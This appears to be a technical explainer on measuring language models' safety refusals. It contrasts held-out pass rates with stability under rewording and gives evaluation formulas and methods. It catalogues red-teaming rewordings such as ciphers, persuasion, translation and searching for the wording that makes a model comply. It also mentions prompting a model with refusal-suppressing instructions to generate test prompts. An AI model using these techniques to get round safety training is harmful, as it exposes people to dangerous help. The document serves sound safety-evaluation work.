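# Stability of Language Models' Safety Behaviour under Input Perturbation, Compared with Held-Out Accuracy

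## What held-out accuracy and stability under noise mean

A language model is a program that generates text, such as the one behind a chatbot. Developers train these models to refuse requests for dangerous help, and evaluators can test the result in two ways. The held-out pass rate measures how often a model behaves safely on requests that were not in its training data. Perturbation stability measures whether the model's decision stays the same when evaluators reword a request. A model that scores well on one test may still score poorly on the other.

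Suppose an evaluator gives two models 100 harmful requests, each in five wordings. In each wording, both models give unsafe answers to 5 of the 100 requests, so both score 95% all five times. But Model A fails on the same five requests each time, while Model B fails on five new ones. The union rate, the share of requests that get an unsafe answer in at least one of the wordings tried, is 5% for Model A and 25% for Model B.

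Models A and B are the extremes. With five wordings and five failures in each, the union rate must be between 5% and 25%, and the pass rates don't determine where in that range a model falls. How much this matters depends on the user. Someone who asks for one thing in one wording, both picked at random, has a 5% chance of getting an unsafe answer from either model. Someone who wants harmful help and tries each wording until one works will succeed with 25 of the requests on Model B but only 5 on Model A. Model A's decisions don't change with the wording, so it answers those five requests unsafely every time.

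### Refusals and how evaluators score them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as generating or translating it. A prompt is the input a user submits to the model. In pre-training, the stage that takes the most computing power, the model learns patterns from a huge body of data. In post-training, developers then refine its abilities and behaviour. Post-training includes safety training, in which developers train the model on extra data meant to make it safer, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. This training adjusts the model's numerical weights until it tends to refuse the examples, rather than giving it a written list of things to refuse, so developers have to test how far that tendency extends to other requests.

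A refusal is an answer that declines or deflects the request. Unsafe compliance is an answer that gives real help with a harmful request. A model can fail to decline and still give no useful help, so *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) scores refusal and unsafe compliance separately for every answer. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. It should be measured too, because a model that refused everything would pass any test made up only of harmful prompts.

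A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), for example, has a base set of 440 unsafe instructions across 44 categories of risk. Most benchmarks give each request in a single wording, called the canonical prompt. When there are thousands of answers to label, the judge is usually another language model. *SORRY-Bench* uses a small model fine-tuned to label each answer as fulfilment or refusal. Zhou and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude, partly because Anthropic made none of the models under test.

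The held-out pass rate is the share of test prompts on which the model behaves safely. Evaluators keep these prompts out of the training data because a model can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes held-out accuracy as the main way to evaluate generalisation, but says it often overestimates a language system's performance.

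### Two properties called robustness

Under a common definition, a machine-learning algorithm is robust if its test error is consistent with its training error, or if adding noise to the dataset leaves its performance stable. Either condition is enough, so two algorithms can both count as robust without sharing either property.

Test error is consistent with training error when the generalisation gap is small, meaning that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data. Both errors can still be high. A model that complies with 40% of the harmful requests in its safety training and 40% of unseen ones has no gap, but it is unsafe. The held-out pass rate is more informative here because it measures performance on unseen requests directly, but an evaluator also needs the training pass rate to calculate the gap.

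Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, call an algorithm robust if its error on a test sample is close to its error on any similar training sample. If safety training included a request for help with forging a passport, the model has to do about as well on a close variant of that request. The definition doesn't require the same of a request about blackmail if the training data contained nothing similar. The common definition lacks this similarity condition and compares performance on the whole test set with performance on the whole training set. The similar wording of the two definitions doesn't show that one came from the other.

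Xu and Mannor prove that their property limits the generalisation gap. They also distinguish it from algorithmic stability, which is how little a learned model changes when its training data change slightly, such as when one example is removed. Algorithmic stability is a property of the training procedure, whereas perturbation stability is a property of the finished model.

The other half of the common definition is stable performance under noise. If "performance" means the average score, a model can meet this condition even when its decisions change. In the opening example, both models score 95% in every wording, but only Model A makes the same decisions each time. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about question answering, where two sets of answers can each be half right and not match on a single question. Detecting this requires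 comparing the answers themselves, not just the proportions that are correct. The paper also treats invariability as independent of correctness, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Several researchers have therefore defined stability at the level of the individual decision. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, call a model consistent if its behaviour stays the same when the input changes but its meaning does not. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) applies this idea to refusals, testing whether a model accepts one phrasing of a request but rejects a close paraphrase. A count of refusals can hide this fault, so perturbation stability for refusals has to cover individual decisions as well as the overall score.

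Official usage tends not to distinguish the two properties. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, defines "robustness or generalizability" as a single property, roughly the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances. (The agency is revising the framework.) Bengio and colleagues call a system robust if it behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attacks, so their definition requires safety as well as stability.

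Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, separate the two properties. They hold that a model must generalise to data like its training data before robustness is worth discussing, but that generalising is not enough. The argument is sound for performance, because a model that does badly in ordinary conditions has no good performance to maintain. It does not apply to decisions, because a model that helps with every harmful request, however the user words it, is as stable as a model can be even though its decisions are wrong.

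*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that safety work should treat robustness and generalisation together, although the machine learning literature treats them separately. It follows aviation, where engineers take software that breaks on odd inputs as a sign of inadequate requirements. On this view, if a learned model fails on slightly abnormal input, someone described the expected inputs too narrowly, and the failure should count towards the same overall error as other failures.

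For a language model, that would mean a test set that includes misspelt, paraphrased and translated requests from the start. This would surely be better than one wording per request, but it would not distinguish Model A from Model B, because both have an average error of 5% over all 500 prompts. To see the difference, the evaluator has to keep track of which wordings belong to the same request.

### Noise in the training data and noise in the prompt

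"Adding noise to the dataset" is ambiguous because it could mean the training data or the test data. *Improving Noise Robustness through Abstractions and its Impact on Machine Learning* (Ibias, Capała and colleagues, 2024), which uses tables of numerical measurements, distinguishes between noise in the training data that recurs in the test data, noise in the training data only, and noise in the test data only.

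The stability of a refusal concerns noise in the input at test time. The model's weights stay fixed while the evaluator changes the prompt and compares the answers. Noise can also occur in the training data, for example as a batch of faulty safety examples that pair harmful requests with helpful answers by mistake. To measure the effect of that noise experimentally, a developer has to train the model again. Outsiders can sometimes plant bad examples in training data, which is a separate security problem, but every user of a chatbot chooses the words of the prompt.

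"Noise" is a slightly awkward word for changes to text. Ibias and colleagues could cap their noise at 10% of the range of the data, but sentences have no such scale, so what matters is whether the right answer stays the same. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a request, whereas a translation may preserve its meaning even though it replaces every word.

Ribeiro and colleagues built this idea into CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes two of its test types that bear on refusals. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the correct label and expects the same prediction. In a directional test, the tester expects the label to change in a particular way. A model that refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog should refuse however the request is phrased, but it should help if asked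 how to keep a dog away from poison. A model that refuses both requests in every phrasing passes the invariance test but fails the directional one.

### Kinds of perturbation

Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that a claim of robustness is hard to assess until someone specifies which changes the model should withstand and how large a drop in performance is tolerable. The usual changes to language model requests are as follows, ordered roughly from least to most disruptive to the text.

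- Typing errors: swapped, missing or doubled letters. A human reader recovers the request without effort, so the meaning stays, barring the odd slip that produces a different word.
- Formatting: capitals, punctuation, line breaks, bullet points. The meaning almost always stays.
- Paraphrase: other words for the same request. The meaning usually stays, but a paraphrase can drop a detail or soften the harmful part. Zhou and colleagues made theirs by machine-translating each request into a distant language and back, and kept only results within a set band of similarity to the original.
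- Translation, including sentences that mix two languages. A good translation keeps the meaning. The test then also depends on how well the model knows the other language.
- Reframing: the request turns into a hypothetical question or a scene in a story, or arrives with a reason attached. Here the meaning is open to dispute.
- Deliberate attack: someone searches for whatever change makes the model comply. The attacker's goal stays the same, though the text may no longer read like an ordinary request.

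Reframed requests are the hardest to classify as meaning-preserving or not. Zhou and colleagues count indirect and hypothetical versions of a request as meaning-preserving, and have their judge check that the harmful intent survives. That seems reasonable when the only change is from "tell me how" to "how might someone", but less clearly so when the new version adds a claim about the user. A question about lethal doses from someone who says they are a nurse is arguably a different question, because the claim, if true, could change the right answer. If the model's decision changes too, that may be judgement rather than instability.

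A deliberate attack differs from the other changes on the list because someone selects it to make the model fail. Bengio and colleagues define jailbreaking as the use of prompts designed to get past a system's safeguards, and a misspelling or a translation can serve that purpose as well as a more elaborate prompt. A hurried user's typing error is natural noise, but the same error is an attack if someone picked it from a thousand candidates because it worked. So a model's failure rate on random rewordings and its failure rate on the worst rewording anyone can find are different quantities, even if every rewording keeps the meaning.

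Benchmarks do not always follow these boundaries. *MAGIC* (2026) lists the 20 variations that *SORRY-Bench* applies to each of its instructions. Six change the writing style, for example by using misspellings, slang, uncommon dialects or role play. Five add persuasion, such as an endorsement from a supposed expert, and five translate the instruction into other languages, including French and Malayalam. The remaining four encode it, for example in Morse code or a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet. An average over all 20 would combine variations that may change the request, such as expert endorsements, with misspellings that clearly leave it the same.

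Encoding a request preserves its meaning, since anyone with the key can recover every letter, but a model may fail to decode the request and give no harmful help for that reason alone. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that a low rate of compliance with encoded requests therefore cannot establish that a model refused them. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to translations into languages the model handles poorly.

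## How generalisation and input stability differ mathematically

We treat a language model as a function f that takes a request x and returns one of two decisions, refuse or help. The right decision is y, and the loss is 0 if f(x) = y and 1 otherwise. A real chatbot can answer the same request differently on different runs, but we assume one fixed answer per request to keep the definitions simple.

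- Generalisation gap: R(f) − R̂(f). Here R(f) is the average loss on new requests from the same source as the training data, and R̂(f) is the average loss on the training data itself.
- Algorithmic stability: the smallest number β such that removing any one training example, then training again, changes the loss on any request by at most β.
- Input stability: P[f(r(x)) = f(x)], the probability that the model makes the same decision about a request x and a randomly chosen rewording r(x). This is perturbation stability in symbols, and it follows the formula for images in Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

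The right decision y is part of the loss, so it affects both the gap and β. The formula for input stability compares two of the model's decisions and doesn't include y, so an evaluator can measure input stability without knowing which decision is right.

### Algorithmic stability and the gap

The definition of β comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, who call it uniform stability. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

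R ≤ R̂ + 2β + (4nβ + M) √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where M is the largest possible loss. Suppose that n is 10,000, M is 1 and δ is 5%. If β is 1/10,000, the error on new requests exceeds the training error by at most about 6 percentage points. If β is 1/100, the formula allows a gap of almost 5, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. (Such a bound is called vacuous.) The theorem is informative only if β shrinks about as fast as 1/n.

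Yes-or-no decisions make this difficult. As Bousquet and Elisseeff point out, if the loss can only be 0 or 1, β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm returns the same function whatever the training data. They instead study a real-valued score whose sign gives the decision. For refusals, a comparable score might be the model's probability of refusing.

For neural networks, β is also hard to calculate. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, report that the usual formulas give vacuous bounds even for small networks. They instead compute guaranteed limits on how far the trained weights could move if someone replaced examples in a particular dataset, then convert those limits into a bound on the expected gap. They have extended this only to fine-tuning classification heads (small final layers that sort inputs into classes) on top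 of large language models, which involves much less than safety-training a whole chatbot.

Algorithmic stability does not constrain how the learned function responds to a reworded request. For example, an algorithm could ignore its training data and always return a function that refuses exactly those requests with an even number of letters. Its β is 0, so its algorithmic stability is perfect, yet the function's decision flips whenever a user removes one letter.

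### Why neither property implies the other

A classifier can be stable and have a small generalisation gap without being accurate. A constant classifier, such as a model that helps with every request or one that refuses every request, is perfectly stable. If half of all requests are harmful, it will be wrong about half the time in both training and testing, so it will have almost no generalisation gap.

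The opposite case is a classifier that does well on new data but has errors close to almost every test point. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) construct one in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by dividing a line into stripes of width ε, with the correct label alternating from stripe to stripe. The best classifier labels every stripe correctly. But an adversary who can move any point by ε can push it into the next stripe, so the classifier fails on every point under attack. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an adversary.

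The example proves the logical claim but models rewording poorly. Moving a point into the next stripe changes its correct label, but the scoring still uses the old one. This is like changing a question about keeping a dog away from poison into one about poisoning the dog, then penalising the model for changing its answer.

Image classifiers provide a better example of how generalisation and input stability can differ in practice. Most of the experiments in this section used image models and date from 2018 and 2019, so their numbers don't indicate how often input changes flip current language models' behaviour. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) tested models that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The largest model classified 85.4% of unmodified test images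 correctly. Since training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, its generalisation gap was at most 14.6 percentage points.

Orhan then made small changes to the pixels, with the same size limit throughout. Accuracy was still 82.6% when the changes came from an attack on a different model. It fell to 29.7% when a ten-step search targeted the model itself, and to 0.0% after fifty steps. So the model had an error near practically every test image, but changes designed for another model seldom caused one. A figure for input stability is hard to interpret unless readers know how the perturbations were chosen and how extensive the search was.

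### Xu and Mannor's bound

Xu and Mannor's kind of robustness does limit the generalisation gap. They divide all possible examples, each a request together with its right decision, into K cells, and treat examples in the same cell as similar. The division must not depend on the training data. An algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, for every training example s and every possible example z in the same cell, the trained model's losses on s and z differ by at most ε.

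For refusals, one cell might contain every wording of the earlier request about forging a passport. If the loss can only be 0 or 1, a single wording whose loss differs from the training example's raises ε from 0 to 1.

Xu and Mannor prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R − R̂| ≤ ε + M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The ε term covers the difference in loss between training examples and their neighbours. The square root covers uncertainty about how common each cell is, since the training data will contain the cells in slightly wrong proportions and may miss some altogether. This uncertainty is greater when there are many cells and few examples. Multiplying by M converts it into loss, on the assumption that the misjudged share of the data incurs the largest possible loss.

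With n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 5% again, and ε = 0, the bound on the gap is 0.12 for K = 100 cells. For K = 10,000 cells it is 1.18, which is vacuous. An analyst can reduce ε by using finer cells, but this increases K, which can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

The constant classifier shows that a small bound on the generalisation gap does not imply a low error rate. If one cell contains all harmful requests and another contains all harmless ones, the classifier has the same loss throughout each cell. K is then 2 and ε is 0, so the bound on the gap is 0.03, but the classifier is wrong about every request in one of the cells.

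Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, reduced the dependence on K. Let T be the number of cells that actually occur in the training data. Their bound is

R ≤ R̂ + ε + ζ [ (√2 + 1) √( T ln(2K/δ) / n ) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n ],

where ζ is the largest loss of the trained model, rather than of any model the algorithm might have returned. K now appears only inside a logarithm. If there are 10,000 cells but only 10 occur in the training data, the example's vacuous 1.18 becomes 0.30. The improvement depends on the data being concentrated in this way. With 100 cells, all of them occupied, the new formula gives 0.86, much worse than the original 0.12.

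Both bounds still contain ε. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) shows that when classes overlap, so that no classifier can be right every time, ε is 1 even for the best possible classifier. The paper instead gives each cell its own ε and weights it by the cell's share of the training data. Suppose the training data cover 100 requests equally and the model's decision flips within five of them. The global ε is 1, but the weighted sum is 0.05. The weighted sum is much closer to what an evaluator would want to know, although finding every flip within a cell would mean checking every possible wording. The paper also notes that a model that generalises well need not come from a robust algorithm.

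In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) define class stability as the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. For a finite set of classifiers, they prove a bound on the generalisation gap that tightens as this distance grows. The proof assumes isoperimetry, which roughly means that any smooth function of the data stays close to its average value. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, stability and test accuracy both rose as the networks got wider. They suggest that the approach suits transformers, the design behind most language models, because it doesn't require the model's output to vary smoothly with its input. However, it does require a way to measure distance between inputs, which is awkward for text.

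### What "weak robustness" means

Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". The definition of weak robustness involves no added noise, so the result does not imply that a model that generalises will also withstand noisy inputs.

Weak robustness compares an algorithm's average loss on its training set with its average loss on fresh test sets of the same size, drawn from the same source. The algorithm is weakly robust if, as these sets grow, the average loss on almost every fresh set ends up no higher than on the training set. The "disturbance" is the replacement of the training set with a fresh set. This definition nearly restates generalisation, so the equivalence of the two is not very surprising.

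Rewordings matter here only to the extent that they occur in that source. If the source consists of neatly written English prompts, a model can be weakly robust and still comply with every misspelt version. If misspelt prompts make up 1% of the source, the model can fail on all of them and add just one percentage point to its average loss. The theorem therefore does not show that a good held-out pass rate guarantees stable refusals. The two are still related, because failures on reworded requests lower the pass rate whenever the test set includes such requests.

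### Splitting the union rate

A simple identity connects ordinary errors with errors under perturbation. Zhang and colleagues define three quantities for a classifier and a permitted size of change:

- Natural error, R_nat: the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong as they stand.
- Boundary error, R_bdy: the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to reach it.
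- Robust error, R_rob: the share for which at least one permitted change, including no change at all, produces a wrong answer.

Then R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy. The union rate splits in the same way, provided that the canonical prompt is one of the wordings tried:

union rate = canonical failure rate + new exposure.

New exposure is the share of requests that the model answers safely in the canonical wording but unsafely in at least one other. The share of requests in the union equals the canonical failure rate plus new exposure, because each of those requests either fails in its canonical wording or fails only in others. In the earlier example, this sum is 5% + 0% = 5% for Model A and 5% + 20% = 25% for Model B. A test with one wording per request can detect only the canonical failure rate.

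Robust error accounts for every change to an input within a set distance, but an evaluator tests only a short list of wordings. The union rate, the share of requests that the model answers under at least one of those wordings, is therefore only a lower limit on the share that some rewording could get it to answer.

New exposure also counts flips in one direction only, from safe to unsafe. Model B answers five requests unsafely in the canonical wording and safely in the other four wordings, so its decisions change on 25 requests, although its new exposure is 20. For someone worried about misuse, the 20 matters more, because the other five requests were already exposed. An evaluator measuring how much the model's decisions depend on wording would count all 25.

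### How close the nearest error is

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates how far an image is from a classifier's nearest error if the classifier fails on, say, 1% of random perturbations of that image. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, so the image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The small images in CIFAR-10 are points in a space with 3,072 dimensions.

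Suppose that a linear classifier gets an image right. Its decision boundary is flat, and every point on the far side is an error. Now add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part follows an ordinary bell curve with the same standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is therefore the area in the tail of the curve beyond the boundary. In symbols, μ = Φ(−distance/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Rearranging gives

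distance to the nearest error = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of the number of dimensions, or 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy of the image, even though the classifier gets 99% of those copies right. In three dimensions, the typical noise would have length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. In a high-dimensional space, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the nearest error, but an attacker can put the whole change into that direction.

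Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that several of them, trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, had errors at roughly the distances that the formula predicts. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality requires no assumption about the classifier. It implies that if a classifier has an error rate of μ under this noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This guarantee applies to the noisy images, not to the clean image at the centre.

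The geometry carries over to text only by analogy. A prompt is a sequence of discrete symbols, so it can't be moved a distance of 0.23 towards a decision boundary. An evaluator could add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent words inside the model, but most of the resulting points wouldn't correspond to any text a user could type. Paraphrases don't follow a Gaussian distribution either, and there is no natural count of the independent directions in which a sentence can vary. Smoothing certificates, which turn a model's behaviour under random noise into a guarantee, face the same difficulty with text. A low failure rate on random rewordings still doesn't mean that an unsafe rewording is hard to find, but the formula can't be used to calculate how hard it is.

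The experiments also suggest that stability may not be a single property. Training against deliberate attacks made image classifiers more accurate under random noise, as the theory predicts, but less accurate on images with simulated fog or altered contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the attack-trained model was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. Similarly, a language model that is stable under typing errors may not be stable under translation.

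Stability on familiar inputs also doesn't guarantee stability on new ones. Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy CIFAR-10 images until it got 99.9% of them right, but it scored 77.5% on new images with the same kind of noise. Accuracy under noise has its own generalisation gap, so evaluators should keep the requests in a stability test out of the training data too.

### Scoring flips separately from accuracy

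Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced separate image-classification benchmarks for accuracy under perturbation and for label flips. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and digital compression, at five levels of severity. It measures how often the classifier labels the corrupted image correctly, or P[f(c(x)) = y]. ImageNet-P contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly, for example by tilting or brightening. It measures how often the label changes, usually from one frame to the next, whether or not either label is correct.

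The flip rates were surprisingly high. When an image was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18, a standard network at the time, changed its label between 15.6% of adjacent frames. The two benchmarks also ranked networks differently. VGG networks, an older design, were worse than ResNets on corrupted images but sometimes at least as stable on ImageNet-P. Adding batch normalisation, a common training technique, to one VGG network made it more accurate on corrupted images but less stable under small perturbations. Larger networks generally improved on both benchmarks, so the two goals didn't necessarily conflict, but each had to be measured separately.

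ImageNet-C also showed how much a robustness result depends on the baseline. The error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet, an early network, to 23.9% for the later ResNet-50. ResNet-50's error on corrupted images averaged about 77% of AlexNet's, but its increase in error from clean to corrupted images was 105% of AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy overall. A resilience gap for refusals is also calculated by subtracting a baseline, so it can stay the same or widen while a model becomes safer in every wording.

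### The claimed trade-off with accuracy

Around 2018, several researchers thought that making a model more accurate made it less robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that those with better test accuracy were generally easier to attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this trade-off is unavoidable in some settings.

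In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, one strong feature of the input agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and a great many weak features are each barely related to the label. A classifier that averages the weak features can be more than 99% accurate, but an adversary who shifts each of them slightly can reverse the average, making the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the adversary. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on this distribution, any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unmodified inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. At 99% ordinary accuracy, that is at most 19%. More training data would not help, because the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the distribution itself.

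In their experiments, however, training against attacks improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many.

This trade-off seems to contradict the finding that errors under noise and vulnerability to attack go together. Ford and colleagues reply that the two results concern different kinds of accuracy. Their result links resistance to attack with accuracy on noisy images, whereas the trade-off is with accuracy on clean ones. Training against attacks can raise accuracy on noisy images while lowering it on clean images. So if the pass rate on canonical prompts falls slightly after such training, a developer can't conclude that the model has become less safe over all wordings.

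The reply is convincing, and there is another reason to doubt that the trade-off is inevitable for refusals. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack destroys evidence that even an ideal classifier would need, whereas a rewording that preserves meaning leaves in place whatever made the request harmful. A model that decided by meaning alone could therefore be both accurate and stable. A model might well learn instead to refuse by adding up weak cues common in harmful training prompts, such as slang or a furtive tone, and someone could remove all of these by rewording the request, much as the adversary shifts the weak features. Whether training can produce a model that decides by meaning, without some loss of accuracy, is an empirical question.

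## How to measure whether a refusal is stable

Measuring how much a model's refusals depend on wording takes six steps: choosing the requests, rewording them, checking the rewordings, running the model, labelling the answers and counting. A mistake in any of the first five can make the refusals look more or less stable than they are.

### Choosing the base requests

Most evaluators take harmful requests from existing benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues drew 370 requests covering physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing from two widely used collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. They removed duplicates first, because these would count twice in every rate. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) studied repeated runs of identical prompts, using the 876 prompts that remained from the same two collections after removing near-duplicates.

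Some test prompts labelled harmful are not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly permitted. A model that answers the dating question in some wordings and refuses it in others is wrong to refuse, but its answers would be counted as unsafe.

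Test requests can also be too blatant. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on words with overtly negative connotations, which makes them a poor imitation of real misuse. If every rewording keeps those words, the evaluator measures the stability of refusals only for requests that contain them.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) kept only prompts that the model refused in their original wording. This selection suits a study of how refusals break down, but it fixes the failure rate on the original wording at zero and excludes any request that the model always answers.

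The set should also include harmless requests, so that the evaluator can measure over-refusal. Ideally, each would share a topic with a harmful request. Zhou and colleagues used 250 harmless prompts from a separate benchmark, and they warn that comparisons between the harmless and harmful prompts are rough because their topics differ.

### Writing the rewordings beforehand

Zhou and colleagues prepared every rewording in advance and sent identical text to all five of their models. They did not ask the models to translate requests before answering them, because a safe-looking result might then mean only that the model translated badly.

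Safety-trained models often refuse to help prepare harmful test prompts. A standard Llama 3 model consistently refused to write the 312 prompts needed for *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), even when told that they were for research, so the paper used a variant with relaxed safety training. Dropping the requests a model won't reword is a worse solution, because the remaining ones would probably be milder.

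Zhou and colleagues mostly reworded prompts with tools that never refuse. Google Translate produced the Chinese translations and the back-translated paraphrases, and a simple program swapped English noun phrases for Chinese ones. Only the indirect questions required a language model, DeepSeek-V3, with instructions that suppressed refusals. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the models under test, so its results on its own rewordings deserve some caution. Three of the four rewordings also depended on the same translation tools, so a quirk of those tools could affect all three.

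### Checking that the intent survives

Rewording can make a harmful request harmless. Some of Heverin's rewordings, for example, asked for a high-level or non-operational description. A model that refuses to write a ransomware note but explains in general terms what such notes contain may have judged both requests correctly. An evaluator who counts changes in refusal would still record this as instability. Counting unsafe answers instead makes the model look safer than a faithful rewording would, because the softened request draws a harmless answer.

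Automatic checks of whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning are easy to run but crude. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, which rewords harmless prompts, represents each prompt's meaning as a vector, or list of numbers. It requires a similarity of at least 0.60 between the vectors of the original and the paraphrase, and at most 0.90 overlap in their characters, to exclude trivial edits. But "how to poison a dog" and "how not to poison a dog" can easily pass a similarity test despite their opposite meanings.

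Zhou and colleagues' judge found that 92–94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. The same judge scored the models' answers, so a systematic error in its judgments could affect both steps. An evaluator can recalculate the results without the rewordings judged to have changed the intent, but some requests will then have fewer wordings than others, giving the models fewer chances to fail on them.

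Human review is slower but probably more reliable. For *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each harmless query, then checked and corrected every paraphrase by hand.

### Running the model and labelling the answers

The evaluator should vary only the wording. Zhou and colleagues used one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. They also limited answers to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which they acknowledge could cut off an answer before the harmful detail appears. Answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0, so the evaluator also needs to measure the noise floor, which is how often the result flips when the identical prompt is run again.

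The crudest way to label the answers is to search for phrases such as "sorry" or "can't", as *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* did. This can mislabel an answer as a refusal when the model apologises and then helps. When Zhou and colleagues tried a keyword detector, it missed most of the unsafe answers that their judge found.

Partial answers are harder to label. Larsen had the judge choose between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. On average, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of prompts. This share fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as full compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a five-level scale and treated everything from partial compliance upwards as harmful. The way evaluators count partial answers can halve the result, so they should decide on it before they see the data.

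Translated requests may need another label for answers that are neither safe nor unsafe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the judge GPT-4o marked 94 of a Llama model's 311 answers to Swahili prompts as "invalid", and none of its 314 answers in English. As with encoded requests, counting these answers as safe would overstate how often the model refused.

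The judge can also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured unsafe rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true unsafe rate, TPR is the share of unsafe answers that the judge correctly flags, and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method. For a stability test, this would mean checking the judge on each kind of rewording.

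### Counting unsafe answers

Suppose an evaluator tests four harmful requests, each in five wordings, and the first wording is the canonical one. R means the model refuses, and C means it complies. For simplicity, every C is an unsafe answer. The last two columns contain stability scores, which the next subsection defines.

| Request | 1 (canonical) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Majority share | Entropy (bits) |
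|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | R | R | R | R | R | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second | R | R | R | R | C | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Third | R | C | R | C | R | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Fourth | C | C | C | C | C | 1.0 | 0 |

Suppose a test gives a model n requests, each in m wordings. Let uᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gives an unsafe answer to wording j of request i, and 0 otherwise. Then maxⱼ uᵢⱼ is 1 if any wording of request i gets an unsafe answer.

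- Canonical pass rate: 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ₁ = 75%. This is how often the model is safe in the benchmark's own wording.
- Mean pass rate: 1 − (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ = 60%. This is how often it is safe for someone who picks a request and a wording at random.
- Worst single wording: maxⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢⱼ = 50%. This is how often the model fails when someone uses the same wording style for every request and picks the one that works best overall.
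- Union rate: (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ uᵢⱼ = 75%. This is how often someone gets an unsafe answer by trying every wording of a request.
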